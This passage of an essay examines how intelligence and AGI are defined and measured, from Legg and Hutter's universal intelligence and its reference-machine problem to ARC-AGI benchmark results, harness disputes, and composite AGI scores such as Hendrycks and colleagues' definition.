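Every ranking of AI systems so far rests on a list of tasks that somebody chose. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing by counting every task that a computer could simulate. They wanted a single number that would apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. If their formula works, one set of weights is better justified than the rest, so the weighting premise in the argument from many abilities is false.

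### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this mathematical, they treat every task as an exchange of signals, so the agent's inner workings don't matter. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In chess, for example, the actions are moves and the reward comes from winning.

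An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
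- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ is the agent's score.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Here is a toy case with only two environments. In the alternating game, which Legg and Hutter describe, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. Suppose this game takes a 2-bit program and chess a 10-bit one. (Real programs would be much longer.)

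| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Expected reward of a chess program | Expected reward of a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores 0 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The learner scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/1,024, or 0.2, about 200 times as much.

Legg and Hutter had to give some environments more weight than others, because nobody can spread equal weights over an infinite list. They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best guess. For example, if an IQ test question is what comes after 2, 4, 6 and 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but its fifth value is 58. When simple environments get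 most of the weight, an agent that guesses 10 does better on average than one that guesses 58.

A sensible guess can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which the player gets $10 for each "yes", except that the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might answer "no" and survive. Averaging over many environments keeps such luck from counting as intelligence.

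### From random moves to AIXI

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter could still roughly rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. One that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation does better in almost every environment. This second agent also outranks Deep Blue, which can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

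The table-keeping agent fails at the alternating game because it doesn't track its own previous action. An agent with a longer memory can learn to alternate, but it does badly in an imaginary playground with a slide. Resting at the bottom of the slide gives a small reward every turn, while climbing gives nothing at first but a much larger reward on the way down, so an agent that plans two turns ahead will climb.

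The highest possible score on the scale belongs to AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier and that no computer could run. On each turn AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward across all of them.

Human scores are harder to predict. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for signals from the senses. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher than people. A critic could argue from this that the formula measures something other than intelligence, but a definition without human bias has to allow for the possibility that humans rank low.

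The main attraction of Legg and Hutter's definition was its freedom from cultural bias. The people who design an IQ test decide which puzzles to include and how to weight them, and their decisions reflect what their culture values. Legg and Hutter replace these decisions with facts about computation. All the general models of computation that mathematicians have proposed are equally powerful, so computation doesn't seem to depend on any one culture or species. Program length sets the weights, so nobody has to decide how much arithmetic matters compared with interpreting pictures. Unlike an IQ, the score also doesn't depend on how other agents perform.

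### The reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure complexity relative to a reference machine, a particular computer that can run any program. If we switch to a machine with chess built in, on which chess takes 2 bits and the alternating game takes 10, the two games swap weights. The chess program now scores 0.25 and the learner about 0.0008, although neither agent has changed.

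Any reference machine can imitate any other if it first receives a translator program, so changing machines can raise complexity by at most the translator's length. This limit is reassuring in many uses of the theory, such as predicting a sequence, where a different machine adds only a fixed number of mistakes. It is much less reassuring for ranking agents, because a 100-bit translator allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

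Legg and Hutter acknowledged that using a different reference machine could change the relative intelligence of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

### Hell for deviating

Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike worked out how large the effect could be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call their results "entirely negative". They show that, on an unlucky choice of reference machine, AIXI will follow almost any policy, however foolish. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the only requirements are that a computer could carry it out and that it promises some reward. Take the policy of doing nothing:

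1. Describe an environment that behaves just like the usual mixture of all environments for as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward is 0 forever after. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
2. The environment is computable in the sense the theory requires, so it is already on the list. Choose a reference machine on which its program is very short, which gives it most of the weight.
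3. Build AIXI on this machine. It now expects ordinary rewards if it does nothing and almost certain hell if it acts.
4. AIXI therefore does nothing. Everything it observes fits the ordinary environments and the hell environment equally well, so it never finds out that the threat is empty.

Suppose the hell environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture, and AIXI expects a reward of 0.3 from doing nothing. Acting yields 0 in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.01. AIXI will break the rule and act only if the expected reward from doing nothing falls to about 0.01.

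We could replace doing nothing with a policy that scores close to the minimum on the original machine. An AIXI built on the new machine would follow this policy for so long that later rewards would hardly count, so it too would score close to the minimum on the original machine. The most intelligent agent by one machine's standard can therefore be among the least intelligent by another's.

Any computable policy can also score near the maximum. For example, if the measure uses the machine that makes acting likely to lead to hell, even the best possible agent mostly does nothing, so an agent that always does nothing scores almost as high.

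An AIXI built on an ordinary machine can also score almost 0 if the measure gives nearly all the weight to an environment that responds only to the agent's first action. In that environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. An agent that starts differently therefore scores almost 1.

The agent with the lowest score is one that seeks as little reward as possible, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister. Getting so little reward takes as much skill as getting the maximum. If the weights treat high and low rewards symmetrically, an agent that acts at random scores exactly half, so a score near the minimum doesn't indicate random behavior.

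### Dominance over every environment

Dominance requires no weights, but it can't rank any policy above another across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy in this setting, including doing nothing, is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy dominates it.

If two policies behave differently, then at some point, after the same history, one goes left and the other goes right. There is a computable environment that leads both to this point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that goes left and 0 forever to an agent that goes right. Another environment reverses these rewards. Each policy therefore does better than the other in some environment, so neither dominates. These environments need only finite memory, so this would still be true if very complicated environments were excluded.

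So for this list of tasks, the strong version of the claim is true of any two agents that ever behave differently, unless we add weights. But the list is bizarre, because for every way of behaving it includes an environment that punishes exactly that behaviour. Even a major-league centre fielder wouldn't dominate Felten on it, because some of the environments reward players for dropping the ball. That seems a better reason to shorten the list than to doubt that the centre fielder is better at baseball.

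### Natural machines

Nobody would design a computer on which one of the shortest programs permanently punishes an agent for moving. In 2007, Legg and Hutter responded to the problem of choosing a reference machine by limiting its complexity. They reported that the ranking of their simple agents did not change much from one natural machine to another. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and hope that these bad examples will help others find a good one.

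So far nobody has said exactly what makes a machine natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the probabilities his method needed turned out not to exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine, but as Leike and Hutter point out, someone then has to choose the standard machine.

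Requiring short translators also doesn't exclude the machine that threatens hell. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a threat about as strong as the one above adds only 7 bits to the length of an ordinary program. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy that AIXI must follow, but a policy of doing nothing takes very few bits to describe.

Appealing to natural machines is still a reasonable answer to the worst cases, because switching between two ordinary programming languages probably wouldn't rank an agent that does nothing above a capable one. But the switch could easily change the order of two closely matched agents, much as changing the weights on a leaderboard can. Universal intelligence therefore doesn't refute the middle version of the claim, that no single ranking is correct, because its ranking depends on the choice of machine.

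Anyone who builds a practical test has to make this choice. The C-test, a series-completion test that Hernández-Orallo helped design, also counts the time a program takes to run, which makes complexity possible to calculate. The series a, d, g, j, whose next letter is m, has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which interleaves two simpler series and continues with g, has a complexity of 12. In 2013, Legg and Joel Veness instead tested agents on environments generated as random programs in a very small programming language.

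### No free lunch

Some critics have also argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to these theorems, every method of searching for good solutions does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weights.

A simple prediction task shows the same effect. Someone sees the first three digits of a four-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the fourth. If all 16 possible strings are equally likely, guessing that the fourth digit repeats the third is right in 8 cases, and so is guessing that it differs. Any other rule also has a 50% chance of being right.

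Legg and Hutter answer that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. This is mathematically correct, but it means that a learner outranks an agent that acts at random only because the measure gives more weight to environments with patterns a learner can exploit.

That preference has some justification, because our world is full of such patterns and animals that learn them tend to eat better. Weighting all possible problems equally would be absurd for anyone who wants an agent to be useful here. But this justification comes from experience of our world, so it supports a ranking for worlds like ours better than a ranking for every possible environment.

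### Environments as voters

The election in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, where environments vote for whichever agent earns more reward, comes from the mathematician Samuel Alexander. Majority voting could produce a cycle, like the one among P, Q and R, so Alexander needs another way to decide which groups of environments settle the result. An ultrafilter is a list of winning groups that meets three conditions:

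- For any group, either that group or the group of all the other environments is on the list, but not both.
- A winning group still wins if more environments join it.
- The environments that two winning groups have in common also form a winning group.

The last condition prevents cycles. Suppose P earns more than Q throughout one winning group, and Q earns more than R throughout another. In the environments that the two groups share, P earns more than R. Those environments form a winning group, so P ranks above R.

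If finitely many environments vote, every ultrafilter makes one of them a dictator, as we would expect from Arrow's theorem. With infinitely many environments, some ultrafilters have no dictator. These rank all agents, sometimes with ties, and meet all of Arrow's conditions.

These rankings have little to do with practical ability. When no single environment is a dictator, no finite group of environments can decide the ranking. One agent could therefore lose to another at every task anyone will ever attempt and still rank above it. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but nobody can write one out in full.

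There are also many such rankings. By Leike and Hutter's argument about environments that punish particular behaviour, two agents that act differently can each win in infinitely many environments, so different ultrafilters may rank them in opposite orders. Alexander doesn't present any of these rankings as the correct one, and admits that true intelligence is probably not totally ordered. A complete ranking of all agents is mathematically possible, but its existence is poor evidence that intelligence has a single scale.

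### Chollet's definition

Universal intelligence depends only on how much reward an agent gets. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, apparently without any intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care whether success comes from a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Leike and Hutter confirm that a table of AIXI's actions for enough turns would score arbitrarily close to AIXI.

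François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, took the opposite view in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The table has a great deal of skill, but any intelligence belongs to whoever filled it in. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Leaving out some details, his formula is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

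value of the task × skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is whatever evolution or a programmer built in. Generalising is harder when the test differs more from the practice. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game and both start with 20 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 30 units of experience and the other needs 480. Adding knowledge and experience gives denominators of 50 and 500, so the first system is ten times as intelligent at this task, even though the two play equally well.

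Chollet's definition also depends on choices about which tasks count and how valuable each one is, and his formula includes these choices explicitly. He thinks a useful test should cover roughly the range of tasks that people can learn, which makes it a test of human-like general intelligence. The full formula measures knowledge and experience by program length, so it can't be calculated exactly, and its results also depend on the choice of reference machine.

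### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published a test along with the definition. It is now the first in the ARC-AGI series, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation maintains. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, so that nobody gains much from extra knowledge. They also differ from one another to make practice less useful.

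*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 percent, and together solved every one. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. The claim that "humans can solve 100 percent" therefore applies to people collectively, and an individual may well score less.

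In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent. Faisal also mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 23.5 percent for Beam 1.0, a language model that Reflection released in October 2026. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed, but a specialised system can evidently do quite well on a test meant for general ability.

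ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games first. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A system that needs a lot of trial and error to solve a level therefore gets less credit, in keeping with Chollet's definition.

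Early scores were close to zero. According to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 percent. By that summer, The Decoder reported 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then disputed how ARC Prize had tested its model.

### One model, two scores

The dispute was about memory. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model can write notes to itself between moves, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a set-up that keeps the reasoning and summarises older material when it gets too long. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol could not get past the first level in the standard set-up but solved all six in OpenAI's. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that Sol did better than Opus 5 with these settings.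 (Three times 7.8 percent is still below 30.2, so OpenAI must have started from a different baseline.)

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its adapted set-up lets a model use the memory features that its own developer provides. These are the results for three leading models in late 2026:

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
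| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Mowshowitz reported the lower standard score for Fable 5.2 in November, and Faisal reported the higher one in December. ARC Prize lists 97.72 percent for Fable 5.2 alongside the other two models' adapted scores, so it is presumably adapted too. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by about 10 points in the standard set-up and trails it by about 2 in the adapted one. The 2-point gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because all three adapted scores are close to the maximum.

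The test set-up can affect a model's score more than how long the model thinks. ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The model's best score in the standard set-up was 62.7 percent, at maximum effort. In the adapted set-up, it scored 96.7 percent with reasoning turned off. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score. The headline goes too far, because the adapted set-up only lets the model keep its own earlier work and contains no information about the games.

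The right score to use depends on the comparison. The standard set-up is useful for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same interface. The adapted set-up lets a model remember its earlier reasoning, as the people who set the benchmark could, so it is probably fairer for comparing a model with a person. A model that needs special software to do this has a limitation, but it matters little to a customer who will always use that software.

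In a third set-up, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote programs for individual games, including one that found routes through a maze and another that predicted guards' movements. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no such help. As with Otto and his notebook, someone has to decide what counts as part of the system being scored.

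Competition entries depend on even more surrounding software. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model compressed to run on a single graphics card. The model records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out and saves reusable scripts. The entry scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, which Frieder credits to many complementary design choices rather than any one component.

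### Efficient at what

GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted set-up at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96 percent of levels, and on average it used about half as many. By this measure, it learned the games more efficiently than a typical person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in this kind of efficiency even after machines could complete the games.

It was much less efficient by cost. The run cost $17,332, which is at least $128 per game, since ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it. Electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost for this reason.

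Anyone who defines intelligence as efficiency has to choose which resource to measure. Chollet's formula counts experience, so the comparison by actions fits it better. But that comparison leaves out the experience Astra gained from its training data before it saw the first game, and the years of life behind a human player's common sense. Nobody knows how to put these on one scale.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection to tests made of whatever machines currently fail also applies to the ARC-AGI tests, but only partly, because ordinary people must be able to solve every puzzle or game. Even so, a score of 90 percent on one version can't be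 compared directly with 90 percent on the next.

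## How artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are defined and tested

Deciding whether a machine is an AGI requires a definition with a threshold. Without one, a score of 97 percent on a set of games can't settle the question. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have written many such definitions. Some require a machine to beat people at everything on a list, some let it fail at part of the list, and some add up its results. The claim that minds have no single correct ranking is a problem only for definitions that need to weight the items on the list.

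### Better than people at everything

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is less strict, requiring superiority in virtually all domains of interest rather than in all intellectual activities. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

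Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass every human at every intellectual activity, so we can rank it above humans without deciding how much weight each activity deserves. Neither the middle nor the strong version of the no-ranking claim therefore applies to his definition.

The later wordings are more realistic but less exact. If a list has 200 cognitive tasks and "virtually all" means 95 percent of them, a machine can fail any ten and still meet the definition. Few people will care if it fails ten parlour games, but a machine that cannot plan a week's work or remember yesterday's meeting may be unable to hold a job. The percentage also depends on how finely the list divides each activity, so a small part of the weighting problem returns. "Greatly" and "significantly" also require a measure of how far one performance exceeds another, though only within each domain. Chess already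 has such a measure, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

These definitions are easy to apply to a machine with uneven abilities, which isn't superintelligent while it has important weaknesses. The leading models of late 2026 clearly have some, since they still fall short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. One bad failure can show that a machine isn't superintelligent. Confirming that it is would be much harder, because no finite set of tests can prove that it has no weakness left.

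### Most tasks, counted by money

Definitions of AGI usually set a lower bar. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare this with Google's wording, which requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and with Microsoft's remark that people often take AGI to mean matching humans at all tasks. They point out that "human" in these definitions could mean the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random.

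"Most" also requires a way of counting. OpenAI's wording suggests counting by economic value, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has turned that idea into a test. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would apply it once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

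Weighting jobs by pay is a serious answer to the objection that all weights are arbitrary, because test designers don't set wages. But wages change, partly in response to AI. Suppose AI can do jobs that make up 52 percent of all wages, including accounting at 6 percent. If firms then hand their accounting to AI, and accounting wages fall almost to zero, the jobs AI can do make up 46 of the remaining 94 points, or 49 percent. AI has then dropped below the threshold without losing any ability. Using the wages of a fixed base year would prevent this, but the weights would go out of date.

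### Levels of breadth and depth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine definitions and proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. The grid classifies systems by performance, meaning how they compare with people at a task, and by generality, the range of tasks they can do. The tasks are non-physical and include learning new skills. A system's place on the grid depends on what it can do, regardless of how it works inside or whether anyone has put it to use.

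| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
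| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill. A system that writes English is compared with fluent, literate adults, so the average person would fall short of "Competent" in many skills.

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so their overall rating was Emerging. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that systems from about 2024 received the same rating under the scheme.

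The rule about most tasks produces some odd results for very uneven systems. A system at the 99th percentile on six tasks out of ten and at the 10th on the other four is a Virtuoso AGI. One at the 49th percentile on all ten is only Emerging, although it does much better than the first on four tasks. If a test designer splits each of those four tasks in two, the first system is strong on only 6 tasks out of 14 and falls to Emerging as well. The levels avoid adding up points from different tasks, but counting tasks is still a form of weighting, so the middle version of the claim still partly applies to them.

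*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for having only two columns, narrow and general. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. Their scheme can distinguish a system that does a dozen tasks from one that does a thousand, but it still needs a rule for when two tasks are different enough to count separately.

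### A minimum for every ability

Some of the same researchers have since proposed testing all cognitive abilities instead of most of them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system and a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The system would receive a percentile for each faculty but no overall score.

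In one of Burnell and colleagues' three example profiles, a system is below the human median on at least one of ten faculties. Such a system has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. If a system is above the median on all ten, they write that it can match at least half of the sample, but this holds only for each faculty separately. A system barely above every median outscores on all ten faculties only the people who are below the median on all of them. That would be 1 person in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, and 1 in 11 if scores follow normal curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5. By symmetry, under the same assumptions, only 1 person in 11 is above the median on all ten, so about nine people in ten would fail a test that required it.

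Their last example, a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, is easier to interpret. At most 1 percent of people beat the system on any given faculty, so at most 10 percent beat it on at least one of the ten. It therefore dominates at least 90 percent of the sample, whatever the correlations between faculties.

This method doesn't require weighting the faculties against each other, though a tester still has to combine scores on several tasks into one score for each faculty. It has no results yet, and the profiles in the paper are imaginary. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

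Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a separate number for unevenness. They express each result as the number of standard deviations above or below a human average, cap extreme values, and take the standard deviation of the results. With two tasks, this jaggedness index is simply half the gap between them. Their worked example uses a mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles:

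| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better and more even than the older one because it improved most where the older one was weak. But the mathematics results compare the models with entrants in a competition for strong school students, while the puzzle results compare them with a less select group. Against ordinary adults, both models would score higher in mathematics and look less even overall. The index also doesn't measure how good a system is, since one that is equally bad at everything gets a perfect score of 0.

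### A composite score for AGI

The best-known attempt to put a number on AGI comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they borrow from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the hierarchy of broad and narrow abilities that guided the design of most modern IQ tests. They choose ten broad areas and give each 10 percent of the total. The last two columns show how much of each area GPT-4 and GPT-5 had mastered:

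| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 20% | 40% |
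| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from the day before | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

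Each area has its own internal weights. For example, 6 of the 10 points for retrieval are for producing ideas and words fluently, and 4 are for not making things up. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the points for not making things up. Weighting the areas equally still favors some abilities over others. Three of the ten areas concern memory, so memory gets 30 percent of the total and on-the-spot reasoning gets 10 percent.

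Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Here is what happens under a few of them:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal areas | 27% | 57% |
| Half for long-term memory storage, the rest shared equally | 15% | 32% |
| Only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 60% | 97% |
| Only memory, vision, hearing and speed | 15% | 35% |

GPT-5 could be a third of the way to AGI or almost there, depending on the weights, so "57 percent of the way" has meaning only for this particular list. But no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scores higher in every row. In the detailed results, GPT-5 does better on 18 of the 47 components and equally well on the other 29, which means that it dominates GPT-4 in the order theory sense.

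Other pairs would be harder to rank. An imaginary model would also total 57 percent if it scored 60 percent on memory storage and 40 percent on mathematics but matched GPT-5 on everything else. Someone who wants a personal assistant might prefer it to GPT-5, while an engineer probably wouldn't.

The weights affect the progress score, but they don't affect whether a system counts as AGI, as long as they are all positive. Each area, such as mathematics, is worth at most 10 points, so a system can reach 100 percent only by getting full marks in every area. The middle version of the claim therefore applies to the progress score but not to the definition. The choice of areas and tests still matters, because removing memory storage from the list or using easier tests within an area would make the threshold easier to reach.

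The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, and many university graduates would score lower. They deliberately left out physical skills, and their examples are all in English.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits several families of AGI definitions, also concludes that the systems of 2025 fail because the standard applies to the whole profile. It recommends separating the theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for machines. People who publish a score should disclose those decisions.

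### Averages that punish weakness

A system with an AGI score of 90 percent and nothing for memory storage would sound nearly finished, but it would forget every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example themselves and recommend publishing the profile with the score. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes the way of averaging, using the generalised mean:

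Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores for the n areas. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak areas count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Fourati also averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. The figures for GPT-5 come from an earlier total of 58 percent:

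| | Ordinary (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Averaged over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The same profile can therefore give anything from 58 percent to 0. The 16 percent is especially sensitive to the number that replaces zero. A true geometric mean is 0 whenever one area is 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing GPT-5's zero for memory storage with 1 percent instead would give about 39 percent. Raising that area to 30 percent would add only 3 points to the ordinary average but lift the geometric mean above 50 percent.

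Fourati prefers the averaged figure, 24 percent, partly because it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak support, because the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition reached more than 91 percent, and scores that rise so quickly can't show which way of averaging is right. The argument about bottlenecks is better, because if a job needs both memory and reasoning, extra reasoning doesn't make up for having no memory. But how far one ability can replace another depends on the job, so there is no reason to expect one value of p to suit every purpose.

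### Smarter than a large organisation

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use universal intelligence, the average reward over every computable environment, as the background for their definitions. They describe a continuum from human-level AGI through artificial superintelligence (ASI) to AIXI. They think this continuum makes exact thresholds unnecessary, as long as AGI and ASI are far enough apart.

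Their working definitions are more concrete. An AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As a rough guide, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

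The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. Otherwise they could build an ASI to solve the problem for them, and no machine could ever beat them. Genewein and colleagues also consider defining an ASI as a system whose results no longer improve when a large group of people is added to it. They reject this definition partly because AI might make people so much more capable that a system would need to far exceed ordinary superintelligence to qualify.

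These definitions rely little on universal intelligence. Nobody can calculate it, and its rankings depend on the choice of reference machine. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. Without it, the definitions would lose the claim that all minds lie on one continuum but keep the comparison with groups of experts. That comparison is made task by task, so the strong version of the claim does not apply to it. The middle version applies only to the vagueness of "most" and "virtually all".

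Nobody can run the experiment with tens of thousands of experts, but problems that whole fields failed to solve for decades are a rough substitute. AI systems have now solved several. Genewein and colleagues mention OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. They also list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Machines can evidently outperform a field of specialists on some problems, while the leading models still make poor research assistants at Epoch AI. A system with such uneven abilities isn't an ASI under this definition. Genewein and colleagues expect this unevenness and predict that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

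### The case for dropping the words

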